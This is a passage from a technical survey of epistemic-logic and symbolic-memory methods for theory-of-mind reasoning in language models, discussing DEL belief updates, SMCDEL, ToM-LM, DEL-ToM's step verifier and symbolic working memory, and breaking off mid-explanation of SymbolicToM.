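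Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with only two events can produce this outcome. The smallest model that works has three events, and its arrows already have the same shape as those in the final state. To write it, a translator would have to work out what everyone ends up believing before formalising "Mary moves the chocolate", so the solver would have little left to compute.

Bolander uses "faithfulness" for the property he wants instead: each action in the story should correspond naturally to one formal action, without any ingenuity or added information. This is a property of the formal language, not of any single translation, but it makes a faithful translation much easier to write. Some choices remain. For example, Bolander mentions another reasonable rule for oc, under which anyone watching a person also notices when that person starts or stops watching someone else. Both rules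 give the same results for the stories he formalises, but they may give different results for others.

Dissing and Bolander later put a DEL-based reasoner on a humanoid robot and reported that the robot could pass false-belief tasks (*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, 2020).

### When John hears the truth

In the simple story, John is outside and wrongly believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Suppose someone now calls out, so that both characters can hear, that it isn't there. A person in John's place would change his mind, but in the model the announcement rules out every world John considered possible, so he counts as believing every statement, including contradictions.

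A public announcement of ¬p is an event model with one event, "tell". Its precondition is ¬p, it changes no facts, and everyone has an arrow from "tell" to itself. The product update goes as follows:

1. The precondition is true at (w, move) and false at (w, nothing), so only one world remains.
2. Mary's arrow from (w, move) led back to itself, and it survives.
3. John's only arrow led to (w, nothing), which has gone, so he has no arrows left.

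B_John φ is true if φ is true at every world John considers possible. He now considers none possible, so the condition holds automatically for every φ. He believes that the chocolate is in the drawer, that it isn't, and every other statement. A solver that tested the answer options one at a time would accept them all. Mary's arrow leads to a world where John believes everything, so she believes that he does.

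According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who believes p will in general believe every formula after a truthful announcement of ¬p, because an announcement only removes possibilities. John's arrows excluded (w, move) when it was created, and the update gives him no way to reconsider it.

The property he has lost is *seriality*, which requires every agent to have at least one arrow from every world. Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* explains why an update can break this property but not others, such as transitivity. Transitivity requires that if there are arrows from u to v and from v to w, there is also one from u to w. Removing worlds can't break a rule like this, because if u, v and w all remain, so does the arrow from u to w. Removing worlds can break seriality, because the update may delete the only world that an agent's arrow reaches. Van Eijck calls this a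 "glitch" and names it as one of the reasons logicians began to study belief revision within DEL.

Bolander avoids the glitch by leaving announcements out. His two templates have no preconditions, so they never delete a world, and everyone keeps at least one arrow. These templates are enough for the Sally–Anne test and the chocolate task, but Bolander says his framework can't handle some older tests, such as one in which a parent lies about a birthday present. The framework also has no direct way to represent John walking back in and seeing the empty drawer. His return only changes who sees whom, and if we add "John looks in the drawer" as an ordinary announcement, the collapse comes back.

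Another solution is to allow only announcements consistent with what every agent already believes. The encyclopedia shows that this restriction preserves seriality under some further conditions. But it rules out telling John that he is wrong, which is the case we wanted to model.

The standard repair is to rank the worlds by plausibility. Bolander points to plausibility models, which Baltag and Sonja Smets developed, as the way to handle lies and corrected beliefs. In such a model, John's arrows no longer exclude the move altogether. He can't rule out either world, but he finds (w, nothing) more plausible than (w, move). The rule for belief becomes:

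B_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at all the most plausible worlds that i can't rule out at w

Before the announcement, John's most plausible world is (w, nothing), so he still believes p. The announcement deletes that world. The most plausible one left is (w, move), where p is false, so he now believes that the chocolate is no longer in the drawer. Mary believes that he has changed his mind, since she can follow the same reasoning. If John only half trusts the speaker, the update can move (w, nothing) down his ranking instead of deleting it, in case the speaker is wrong.

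But somebody has to supply the ranking. With two worlds, it is easy to say that John finds "nothing happened" more plausible. If the chocolate could be on the table, in the fridge or in Mary's pocket, we probably can't tell from the story which he would find most plausible. He might suspect Mary before anyone speaks, if he knows she likes chocolate. Bolander raises this possibility for Sally and sets it aside, because the test assumes that nobody reasons about motives.

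### Knowledge or belief

The arrows can represent knowledge instead of belief, but then they have to meet stricter conditions. Logicians usually use the system S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

| Condition on an agent's arrows | What it means | S5 (knowledge) | KD45 (belief) | Always survives an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | What the agent knows is true | Yes | No | Yes |
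| Serial: every world has at least one arrow | The agent's beliefs are consistent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transitive: two arrows in a row imply a direct one | The agent knows what they know | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Euclidean: two arrows from one world imply arrows between their targets | The agent knows what they don't know | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The last column assumes that the arrows between events meet the same condition.)

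The important difference is in the first row. In S5, the actual world is always among those John considers possible, so he can't be certain of something false. This also prevents the collapse, because an announcement must be true and therefore removes neither the actual world nor John's arrow from that world to itself.

But S5 can't represent the chocolate story as we told it. If John has an arrow from "move" to "nothing", S5 also requires one from "move" to itself and one from "nothing" back to "move". With those arrows added, John considers both worlds possible after the update, so the solver returns that he doesn't know where the chocolate is. That sensibly describes someone who has left the room, but the question in a false-belief task is where he thinks the chocolate is, and "he doesn't know" isn't one of the options.

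Nested questions also work differently for knowledge and belief. If Mary knows that John knows that p, then p is true and Mary knows it too. Hintikka called this property transmissibility and noted that belief lacks it. Mary can believe that John believes p while believing that p is false. Bolander shows that an agent whose beliefs were transmissible could never attribute a false belief to anyone without contradicting itself. The same is true of an agent that assumes everybody else shares its beliefs.

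The modeller therefore has to choose a logic before writing any formulas. S5 suits puzzles in which people lack information and everything they hear is true. Stories in which a character misses a move and is never corrected need a logic of belief. If a character has a false belief and later learns the truth, a belief logic with ordinary announcements fails, and the modeller needs plausibility rankings. A language model that translates stories for a solver has to use the logic the system's designers chose, and if that logic is wrong for the story, even a careful translation gives the wrong answer.

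### What SMCDEL does

SMCDEL is a model checker for DEL by Johan van Benthem, Jan van Eijck, Malvin Gattinger and Kaile Su. Sileo and Lernould used it to label MindGames, and in *ToM-LM*, Tang and Belle (2024) have a language model write SMCDEL's input. Its developers have extended it beyond S5, but Sileo and Lernould describe the version they used as an announcement logic based on S5. MindGames has no false-belief problems, although Tang and Belle refer to "false-belief" problems in it.

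The input has four parts: a list of yes/no variables, a *law* that every possible situation must satisfy, a list of the variables each agent can observe, and a formula to check, which may include announcements. The first three parts determine the worlds and arrows, so the user doesn't list them. A world is any setting of the variables that satisfies the law, and an agent can't tell two worlds apart if every variable the agent observes has the same value in both.

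This makes it easy to vary a puzzle. Adding a mirror to the muddy-forehead problems in MindGames lets everyone see their own forehead too. In another set of problems, each person knows only whether they themselves are thirsty.

In one example, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads. The variable a means that Alice is muddy, and b means that Bob is. Alice observes b and Bob observes a. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, so the law becomes a ∨ b (∨ means "or"). SMCDEL then translates each statement about knowledge into an ordinary formula with no knowledge operators. "Alice knows φ" becomes "for every setting of the variables Alice can't observe, if the law holds, then φ".

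1. *Does Alice know that she is muddy?* She can't observe a, so we try both values. If a is true, there is nothing to check. If a is false, the law requires b, so that case is ruled out only when b is false. "Alice knows a" therefore reduces to ¬b, meaning that she knows she is muddy exactly when Bob is clean. Bob is muddy, so she doesn't know.
2. *Bob says that he doesn't know whether he is muddy.* By the same calculation, he would know only if Alice were clean, so his statement reduces to a. SMCDEL adds this to the law, which becomes (a ∨ b) ∧ a, or simply a.
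3. *Does Alice know now?* Every setting that satisfies the new law makes a true, so she does.

SMCDEL stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams. Each is a compact flowchart of yes/no tests on the variables, and if the tests always come in the same order, two formulas with the same meaning produce the same reduced diagram. The program can therefore check whether a formula holds in every situation the law allows just by comparing diagrams.

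### How the cost grows

If nobody knows anything about 20 independent facts, a model checker that lists worlds one by one must list 2^20 of them, or just over a million. SMCDEL needs 20 variables for the same problem, although its diagrams can also become very large in some cases.

Updates also multiply the worlds. If preconditions don't rule out any combinations, a state with |W| worlds and an event model with |E| events give |W| × |E| new worlds. Suppose Mary moves the chocolate ten times while John is away. Each move doubles the number of worlds, so the formula gives 1,024. Only two of them matter, the one where all ten moves happened and the one where none did, because no sequence of arrows leads from the actual world to any of the others. Bolander drops the unreachable worlds, which keeps the model tiny for a simple story. This helps less when characters are unsure which of several things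 happened, since each possibility they consider stays reachable.

Event models can be large too. An ordinary event model that works for any combination of onlookers needs one copy of "move" for each combination, plus "nothing". With n people, that is 2^(n−1) + 1 events, or 17 for five people. Bolander's edge-conditioned template always has two. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (2025) lets the conditions depend on the world at either end of an arrow. It uses these conditions to model people who notice only part of an event, such as someone who hears only half of an announcement, and proves that the saving is also exponential in this case.

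According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, checking a formula with public announcements takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model and the formula. With general event models, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Planning is harder still, because no program can decide in every case whether some sequence of events would lead to a given belief state. The chocolate story has only two people and one unseen move, so the update takes a few table lookups, and the difficult part is writing down correctly who saw what.

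## Using epistemic logic as a solver or to train a verifier

A story must be translated into logic before a solver can apply any updates, and a language model is the obvious choice for the translation. In ToM-LM (2024), a language model translates each problem and a model checker works out the answer. DEL-ToM (2025) uses the logic only to prepare training data. The logic is used to label reasoning steps as right or wrong, and a neural network is trained to predict these labels. When a user asks about a new story, the network evaluates the reasoning steps without using the logic.

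ToM-LM and DEL-ToM both call the resulting reasoning verifiable. In ToM-LM, this means that a program derived the answer by fixed rules, whereas in DEL-ToM it means a trained model gave the steps a high score.

### How MindGames generates its puzzles

ToM-LM's results all come from MindGames, the benchmark of muddy foreheads and public announcements. Sileo and Lernould generate each puzzle in abstract form first:

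1. *People and facts.* A program picks two to four people and one yes/no fact about each, such as "Alice's forehead is muddy".
2. *Who can see what.* A grid O has a row for each person and a column for each fact. O_ij = 1 means that person i knows from the start whether fact j is true. In the forehead puzzles, the grid has a 1 everywhere except on the diagonal, because people can't see their own foreheads. In another type of puzzle, people draw red or black cards, and the program decides at random who sees whose card.
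3. *Announcements.* Everyone hears that at least one of the facts is true. Further random announcements may follow about what people know, such as "Alice cannot know whether Bob is muddy". Most of these are negative, since one person's ignorance often tells the others something.
4. *The statement to judge.* This concerns what one person can know, or what one person can know about another's knowledge.

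The program then writes the puzzle in English, using sentence templates, and as SMCDEL code. SMCDEL runs the code, and its output becomes the label. Sileo and Lernould discard puzzles whose premises contradict each other, remove duplicates, and keep equal numbers of true and false statements.

Tang and Belle reproduce a card puzzle with four people. In the code, "VARS 1,2,3,4" declares one variable per card, and variable 2 means that Conrad drew a red card. "LAW Top" allows every combination of colours. "Agentc:1" means that Cara can see card 1, which is Vasiliki's, and "!(1|2|3|4)" is the announcement that somebody drew a red card. The statement to judge is that Cara can now know whether Conrad's card is red.

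### ToM-LM

Tang and Belle fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 150 MindGames puzzles, each paired with its SMCDEL code. Given a new puzzle in English and one worked example, the model writes the code, and SMCDEL returns true or false. Code that doesn't run counts as "I don't know", which is never the right answer.

They tested the system on 200 other puzzles, half of them true and half false, and compared it with three simpler set-ups:

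| GPT-3.5's task | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 58% | 76% |
| Write code for SMCDEL | 49% | 91% (ToM-LM) |

Without fine-tuning, using the solver was no better than tossing a coin, partly because about a fifth of the code didn't run. After fine-tuning, the solver gave a lead of 15 points, or 30 puzzles, too large to be due to chance.

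ToM-LM's lead may not come entirely from the solver. Its training examples contained complete formalisations, which gave the model much more to learn from than the one-word answers used to train the direct method. Training for the direct method also never stabilised. Tang and Belle didn't test a model that learned to write the code and then answered without running it, which would have separated the benefit of the solver from that of richer examples.

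To look for shortcuts in their own data, Sileo and Lernould trained a small six-layer classifier on 11,200 puzzles. It had no access to a solver and wrote no reasoning, but it got 83% of the validation puzzles right, compared with the 91% above. A model can therefore score well on MindGames by learning which wordings go with which answers, if it sees enough examples. ToM-LM's advantage is that it needed only 150 examples.

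The three simpler set-ups all answered "true" too often, which means they accepted conclusions that don't follow. This is a problem with inference in general. Tang and Belle take it as a failure to handle false beliefs, but MindGames contains no false beliefs, and its label "false" only means that the statement doesn't hold.

### Whether MindGames favours the solver

MindGames suits ToM-LM unusually well. A program generates its English from templates, so translating that English into SMCDEL code reverses that step. A parser written for those templates could probably translate every puzzle correctly without a language model. The dataset also includes correct code for every training puzzle, which nobody has for real conversations. SMCDEL can express all the puzzles because they contain only facts, observations and public announcements.

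The labels also come from SMCDEL, so a correct translation always earns a point, even if SMCDEL's definition of knowledge differs from an ordinary reader's. The difference seems small, since the human testers rarely disagreed with the labels, and when they did, it was mostly because they confused "know whether" with "know that". The language model sees only the English and has to recover the right formulas, so the test isn't circular. But the 91% shows that GPT-3.5 learned to translate one family of template sentences, and it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy on a story written by a person.

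HopTrace, the program that searches records of who witnessed what, has a similar advantage on HopToM. You et al. define the right answer to a HopToM question by the same rule that HopTrace's solver applies, so its perfect score with correct records was guaranteed. Its score is more informative when a language model writes the records. On 500 questions about narratives, it averaged 76.6% across four models from 2026, while chain of thought and two more elaborate prompting methods averaged about 55%.

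Hi-ToM is a fairer test because another group wrote it. On Hi-ToM, HopTrace raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 62.5% with chain of thought to 87.6%, but raised GPT-6 Sol only from 80.3% to 82.4%. The old GPT-3.5 results probably overstate what a solver would add to a strong current model.

### DEL-ToM and its Process Belief Model

Wu and colleagues want to improve small language models without retraining them. They have the small model write many reasoning traces for the same question and use a judge to choose among them. They are motivated by process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A right answer might be a guess, so they want to check the steps as well.

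In a trace, the model goes through the story one event at a time. After each event, it explains the effect and states the belief that the question asks about. For "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?", it writes "drawer" after the chocolate goes into the drawer, after John leaves, and after Mary moves the chocolate to the table.

The judge is called the Process Belief Model. Wu and colleagues built it in four stages:

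1. They generated 20,000 example problems with Hi-ToM's own scripts.
2. A DEL simulator applied the product update after each event and computed the belief in question.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote traces for the same problems. Its steps were a fairly even mix of right and wrong, so the judge had examples of both.
4. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether each step was correct.

If the judge gives step s_i a score f(s_i) between 0 and 1, and the label y_i is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training makes this sum as large as possible:

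Σ_i [ y_i log f(s_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − f(s_i)) ]

Each correct step adds log f(s_i) and each incorrect step adds log(1 − f(s_i)), so the sum is highest when correct steps score close to 1 and incorrect steps score close to 0. Training took less than three hours on one processor, and the trained judge can score traces from any small model.

Wu and colleagues call the labels "noise-free" because a formal system computes them, so no human annotator or language model has to guess. But the simulator computes only the correct container for each belief, so a step that names the right container for a bad reason would presumably still count as correct. For example, a trace could keep John's belief at "drawer" because "John prefers drawers".

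The trace also follows only one nested belief, the one in the question, from beginning to end. Wu and colleagues argue that a model shows genuine theory of mind only if it can derive the entire sequence of belief states, and in DEL each state includes everyone's beliefs at every depth.

### Best-of-N and beam search

With best-of-N, the small model writes N complete traces, and the judge scores every step of each. Wu and colleagues tried four ways to turn the step scores into one score for the whole trace: using the last score, the lowest, the average, or the product.

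Suppose a model writes three traces about where John thinks the chocolate is. The first ends in "drawer" and the other two end in "table", each with one bad step in the middle. With invented scores, the rules give these results:

| Trace | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, "drawer" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Second, "table" | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
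| Third, "table" | 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Total for "table" | | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

Plain best-of-N picks the highest-scoring trace. The last-step rule picks a trace that ends in "table", because it ignores the bad step, while the average, lowest-score and product rules pick "drawer". Weighted best-of-N adds the scores of all traces with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The average rule then also picks "table", because two mediocre traces together outscore one good trace. Only the lowest-score and product rules still pick "drawer".

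Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. With weighting, the average and last-step rules tended to get worse, while the lowest score and the product were stable. They recommend either of those two.

Beam search uses the judge before the traces are complete. The model writes k first steps and then b continuations of each, which gives k × b partial traces. The judge scores the newest step in each, and the system keeps the best k and repeats until the traces are complete. With k = 4 and b = 4, it would score 16 partial traces at every step and discard 12. This can stop a trace as soon as it goes wrong, but the model must be able to write one valid step at a time. Wu and colleagues found that many smaller models couldn't, so they recommend best-of-N.

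### Results on Hi-ToM

The table gives Hi-ToM accuracy for two of the models. Llama-3.2-3B used weighted best-of-N with up to 1,024 traces, and Qwen3-8B used beam search. "Alone" means accuracy with a single trace and no judge.

| Order of belief | Llama-3.2-3B alone (%) | With judge (%) | Qwen3-8B alone (%) | With judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 68.2 | 85.0 | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| First | 52.0 | 80.0 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
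| Second | 43.2 | 82.5 | 38.8 | 85.0 |
| Third | 37.0 | 82.5 | 55.8 | 95.0 |
| Fourth | 36.8 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |
| Average | 47.4 | 81.0 | 60.4 | 87.0 |

With best-of-N, Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, almost 34 points. Qwen3-4B, which was already at 75.1%, rose to 84.5%. Nearly all the scores with the judge are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests each order had 40 questions. The test is small, but a 34-point gain over 200 questions can't be due to chance.

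It is less clear how much the small model contributes to the result. If a model is right about a third of the time and writes 1,024 traces per question, most questions will have some correct traces. The final score then depends heavily on whether the judge can recognise one, and the judge has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama-3.2-3B. The choice of small model still matters, since Qwen3-0.6B reached only 60.0% with the same judge. But the system as a whole is not small and takes a lot of compute to run, and Wu and colleagues don't report how well the judge would answer the questions itself if trained to do so on the same 20,000 problems.

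Without the judge, majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the traces, didn't improve accuracy, however many traces the model wrote. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dynamic, social nature of theory of mind. A simpler explanation is that voting removes random errors but reinforces errors that a model makes repeatedly. Hi-ToM has fifteen answer choices, so if the wrong answers were scattered at random, a right answer that came up a third of the time would usually win. The failure of voting therefore suggests that the models kept giving the same wrong answer, such as the object's actual location.

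Wu and colleagues write that, for the best-of-N results, they selected the best of the four scoring rules "for each instance". If an instance is a single question, they needed the right answer to know which rule was best. A question would then count as solved if any of the four rules solved it, and no real user could reproduce the score. If an instance is one model at one order of belief, the choice still used the test answers, but the effect is probably smaller. Fixing the rule in advance would have avoided the problem.

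Beam search ranks partial traces by the newest step alone, so it doesn't involve a choice among the four rules. It took Qwen3-4B to 85.0%, which is reassuring because best-of-N gave almost the same result, 84.5%. Llama-3.2-3B has no beam-search result for comparison, so its 81.0% is less certain.

With beam search, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on zero-order questions fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. If there were 40 questions, it got eight wrong instead of one or two. These are the easiest questions in the benchmark because they only ask where an object is, and a program that tracked the object would answer all of them correctly. Either the judge ranked wrong steps above right ones, or writing one step at a time made the model worse. The second explanation can't be true of every model, because Qwen3-4B kept its perfect score under the same procedure. Whatever the cause, the result shows a drawback of running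 the logic only during training. The simulator would have rejected every wrong location, but only the neural judge checked the steps when the model was answering.

### Shared stories and stipulated rules

The judge was trained on thousands of stories in which people enter a room, move vegetables between containers and leave one by one, and it was tested on more stories from the same generator. A high score shows that the judge learned the rules of this kind of story. ToM-LM has the same limitation with MindGames, but its solver at least applies its rules the same way to any formalisation it receives.

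Some of the rules are also conventions of the test, particularly those about what people believe when somebody makes a claim. Wu and colleagues state in their prompt that a speaker expects to be believed, and that a listener believes the speaker if the listener left the room first. The second rule makes some sense, because the person who stayed longer probably saw more. But it doesn't follow from DEL, and in real life a listener's trust depends on other things too.

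The worked example in the prompt shows how odd the results can be. Chloe moves some celery to a green bucket and leaves. Liam moves it again and leaves. Later, when everyone is in another room, Liam announces that the celery is in a white bathtub. The question is where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is.

Owen heard the announcement and knows that Chloe heard it too. If he knows that speakers expect to be believed, he should conclude that Liam thinks Chloe now believes the object is in the white bathtub. The prompt gives the answer as the green bucket, on the grounds that public speech affects only first- and second-order beliefs. That limit does not come from DEL, where an announcement that everyone hears changes beliefs at every depth. A judge that learned the limit would mark the more natural answer, the white bathtub, as an error.

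The cut-off also makes some deep questions easier than they look, because from the third order upwards a model can ignore every claim in the story and still answer correctly. This may be one reason Qwen3-8B scored 95.0% on third- and fourth-order questions with the judge but only 80.0% on questions about where the object was.

### Transfer to Kosinski's stories

Wu and colleagues also tested the judge on Kosinski's human-written false-belief tasks. These include control stories in which the main character sees the object move or hears about it, or in which the object stays where it is. A model that always gave the outdated location would fail some of these controls.

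| Model | Alone (%) | With judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.0 | 27.5 |

Every average rose, and Wu and colleagues say this confirms that the judge is a "genuine verifier" that hasn't just learned surface patterns. The results support this only in part. The two larger models gained four or five points, much less than most models gained on Hi-ToM, although they also had less room to improve. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most, but a score of 18% is far below what guessing between two containers would give. It probably gave no usable answer to many questions, and the judge may have helped by picking traces that were at least well formed. On the false-belief stories, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 14.5% to 12.5%.

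Like the training data, Kosinski's stories are about objects that someone moves while another person is away. The experiment shows that the judge can cope with different wording, but it doesn't test beliefs that come from conversation, as in FANToM, or beliefs that a character infers from someone's behaviour.

Choosing a trace with correct steps doesn't establish causal faithfulness either. The small model may have determined its answer before writing the steps, and the judge never changes a step to check whether the answer changes. Goldman's condition is about the process that produced a belief, but the judge evaluates only the resulting text.

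### Related systems from 2025 and 2026

Like ToM-LM, most other recent systems that combine language models with epistemic logic or a similar formalism run the program while answering. HopTrace and the planning program of Yi and colleagues are examples, though neither uses DEL's worlds and arrows.

*Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (2025) applies the idea to faults in machines. Each agent keeps a Kripke model (a structure of worlds and arrows). When a sensor gives a strange reading, a language model proposes an explanation in words, and the system turns it into a formula. The system then tries an update in which the formula is true, and accepts the update only if nothing contradicts rules from human experts. A wrong explanation still gets through if it is consistent with the rules, just as SMCDEL accepts a false but well-formed translation.

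*Grounded Continuation* (2026) uses a DEL model to check conversations with language models as they happen. Its example is the muddy-forehead puzzle with three children, two of them muddy. The father's announcement and two rounds of answers from the children reduce eight possible worlds to seven, then four, then one. Like DEL-ToM, the system is a verifier, but it uses the logic itself to check. The remaining risk is mistranslation, since the system must first recognise that a child's "I don't know" is a public announcement.

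Epistemic planners use the logic to choose actions that lead to a desired state of belief. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) mentions work by Davila and colleagues that combines this reasoning with a language model to plan interactions around what a user believes. A planner predicts the effects of each action before choosing one, so it too has to run while the system is in use. The study also notes that researchers have designed simpler languages for describing actions because event models are hard to write directly. A language model would have fewer chances to make mistakes if it wrote in one of these languages.

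Fewer systems follow DEL-ToM in using a program only for training. The most similar approach trains the answering model itself by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can check. Wu and colleagues object that developers must repeat this training for every model, and that models trained this way can get worse at other tasks, such as school arithmetic. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) applied this kind of training to theory of mind and reached the conclusion in its title. It trained models to answer rather than to judge, so its result doesn't refute DEL-ToM, but it is a reason to want harder tests of transfer than Kosinski's stories.

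*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) uses the logic both in training and when answering, though its learned part is a small neural network, not a language model. The network learns who saw which event without labels for this, using only the answers to first-order questions, such as where Bob thinks an object is. The rule for belief is written as a smooth function, so the error in a wrong answer can be traced back to the network's estimate of what Bob saw and used to correct it. For a higher-order question, the system applies the same rule once for each person in the chain, up to four times, although training included no nested questions.

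The system learns to decide who saw what, which is the hardest part of the chocolate story to formalise, and uses logic to handle the nested beliefs. It still finds events by matching the sentence templates of generated stories, so it would need something like a language model to read a story in ordinary prose.

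## Keeping facts and beliefs in an external memory

A model checker for DEL needs a description of every world a character considers possible. A simpler program keeps a list of entries, such as "John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer", and updates it as the story goes on. The language model still does part of the reasoning, but the program gives it the relevant entries, so it doesn't have to find them in a long text.

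Language models seem to find it harder to identify which rule applies than to apply it. *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) splits each step of a deduction into *rule grounding*, which finds a rule whose conditions the known facts satisfy, and *rule implementation*, which draws the conclusion. On CLUTRR's family puzzles, GPT-4 applied a single rule well, but its accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and fell further when the prompt listed the rules out of order. Wang and colleagues therefore used a program for grounding and the model for implementation.

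### A memory for facts and rules

Their external working memory has three parts: a fact base, a rule base and a vocabulary, which they call a schema. Each fact and rule appears in both English and Prolog. For example, "Dolores is the sister of Thomas" also appears as sister_of(Dolores, Thomas). A Prolog rule starts with its conclusion, followed by ":-", which means "if":

brother_of(C, A) :- sister_of(B, A), brother_of(C, B)

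In words, if B is A's sister and C is B's brother, then C is A's brother.

The vocabulary lists the names already in use for relations, people and things. The model receives this list whenever it writes an entry, and adds a new name only if no existing one fits. Otherwise it might write located_in in one entry and located_at in another, and a program that compares the two strings would treat them as unrelated.

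The model first turns the problem into entries, one sentence at a time. The system then repeats four steps:

1. *Match the predicates.* The program looks for facts that use the same relations as a rule's conditions. The rule above needs one sister_of fact and one brother_of fact.
2. *Match the variables.* Each letter must stand for the same person throughout. "Mary is John's sister" and "James is Mary's brother" fit together because B is Mary in both. "Clarence is Timmy's brother" doesn't fit, because B would have to be both Mary and Timmy.
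3. *Apply the rule.* The model receives the rule and the matching facts, and writes the conclusion in English and Prolog.
4. *Store the conclusion.* The new fact goes into the memory, and the model judges whether it answers the question.

After the first round, every match must include a fact from the previous round, so the program doesn't repeat old deductions. If the rounds run out, the language model answers by chain of thought instead, as it did for about a third of the CLUTRR and ProofWriter problems.

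### How Marie is related to Louis

Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a CLUTRR story. Harold took his granddaughter Nicole to a basketball match and bought a dress for his daughter Marie. Nicole also went to look at cars with her mother, Beverly, and Beverly's husband, Louis. The question is how Marie is related to Louis, and the problem supplies three rules:

- Your wife's daughter is your daughter.
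- Your daughter's grandfather is your father.
- Your father's daughter is your sister.

The system needs three rounds:

1. Beverly is Louis's wife and Nicole is her daughter, so Nicole is Louis's daughter. Nicole is also Beverly's daughter and Harold is Nicole's grandfather, so Harold is Beverly's father.
2. Nicole is Louis's daughter and Harold is her grandfather, so Harold is Louis's father. Harold is also Beverly's father and Marie is his daughter, so Marie is Beverly's sister.
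3. Harold is Louis's father and Marie is his daughter, so Marie is Louis's sister. This answers the question.

The memory now lists Harold as the father of both Louis and Louis's wife. The rule about grandfathers is wrong, because your daughter's grandfather may be your father-in-law rather than your father. From the story alone, Marie could be Louis's sister or his sister-in-law. Every step follows from the entries and rules, so the execution is faithful, but the system doesn't detect that these entries make a couple siblings. Wang and colleagues assume that new facts about kinship never conflict with old ones, so the program just adds them.

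### Results and ablations

The table compares the memory with chain of thought from the same model. In the fourth benchmark, Boxes, the model must say what is in each of several boxes after six or seven operations.

| Benchmark (number of problems) | Chain of thought, one worked example (%) | Chain of thought, two or three examples (%) | With memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (235) | 83.8 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
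| ProofWriter (300) | 61.3 | 64.3 | 77.3 |
| AR-LSAT (80) | 41.3 | 52.5 | 70.0 |
| Boxes (135) | 91.9 | 97.0 | 100 |

The model was GPT-4o for AR-LSAT and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 for the other tests. Newer models have superseded both, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods. Wang and colleagues ran Logic-LM and SymbCoT as further baselines on ProofWriter and AR-LSAT, and both also scored lower than the external memory method.

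Wang and colleagues' main comparison uses the baseline's results with one worked example, although the prompts for the memory method contained up to three. When both use a similar number of examples, the memory method's lead on AR-LSAT shrinks from almost 29 points to 17.5, or 14 questions.

The memory also depends on someone supplying the rules, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for Boxes. When GPT-4 had to write its own rules instead, the memory scored 83.8% on CLUTRR against 82.1% for chain of thought, a difference of about four problems. On Boxes its lead was larger, 96.3% against 89.6%.

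They then replaced one part of the system at a time. For ProofWriter, these tests used only the problems that need five steps.

| Version | CLUTRR (%) | ProofWriter, five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.3 | 74.7 |
| Model writes all entries at once, not sentence by sentence | 86.8 | 66.7 |
| Model chooses which rule to apply | 83.0 | 73.3 |
| Program applies the rules | 90.6 | 52.0 |
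| Chain of thought | 83.8 | 53.3 |

On CLUTRR, letting the model choose the rules removed the whole advantage over chain of thought. Doing so mattered much less on ProofWriter, which Wang and colleagues explain by noting that its deductions concern a single object.

Having a program apply the rules barely changed the score on CLUTRR but lowered it by almost 23 points on ProofWriter. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than symbolic solvers when the problem's wording is more natural. LINC scored nearly perfectly on ProofWriter with a standard theorem prover, which makes this doubtful. A more likely reason for the drop is that the program Wang and colleagues wrote for this test needed error-free entries, whereas a model that also sees the English can tolerate mistakes in the Prolog translation.

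A final test used CLUTRR problems with five or six steps and changed how the rules appeared in the prompt. With the rules in order of use, the memory scored 74% and chain of thought 66%. Shuffling the rules left the memory at 74% and lowered chain of thought to 64%. The program checks every rule, so the order shouldn't affect it. With two irrelevant rules added to the shuffled list, the memory scored 76% and chain of thought 58%. All the scores are even numbers, which suggests that there were only 50 problems. Chain of thought's eight-point drop would then be four problems.

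### A graph for each point of view

This memory has one fact base, which is enough for family relationships but not for the chocolate story. When facts can change, a new entry replaces any old one it contradicts. Adding "the chocolate is on the table" would erase "the chocolate is in the drawer", which the system still needs to answer questions about John.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymbolicToM, which avoids this by keeping a separate graph for each point of view. The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations, such as "chocolate is in drawer". One graph, G, represents the real world. The others represent beliefs, such as B_John for what John believes and B_Mary,John for what Mary thinks John believes. The user sets the maximum depth of nesting, which was two in the experiments.

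The program reads the story one sentence at a time. When Mary moves the chocolate, it does the following:

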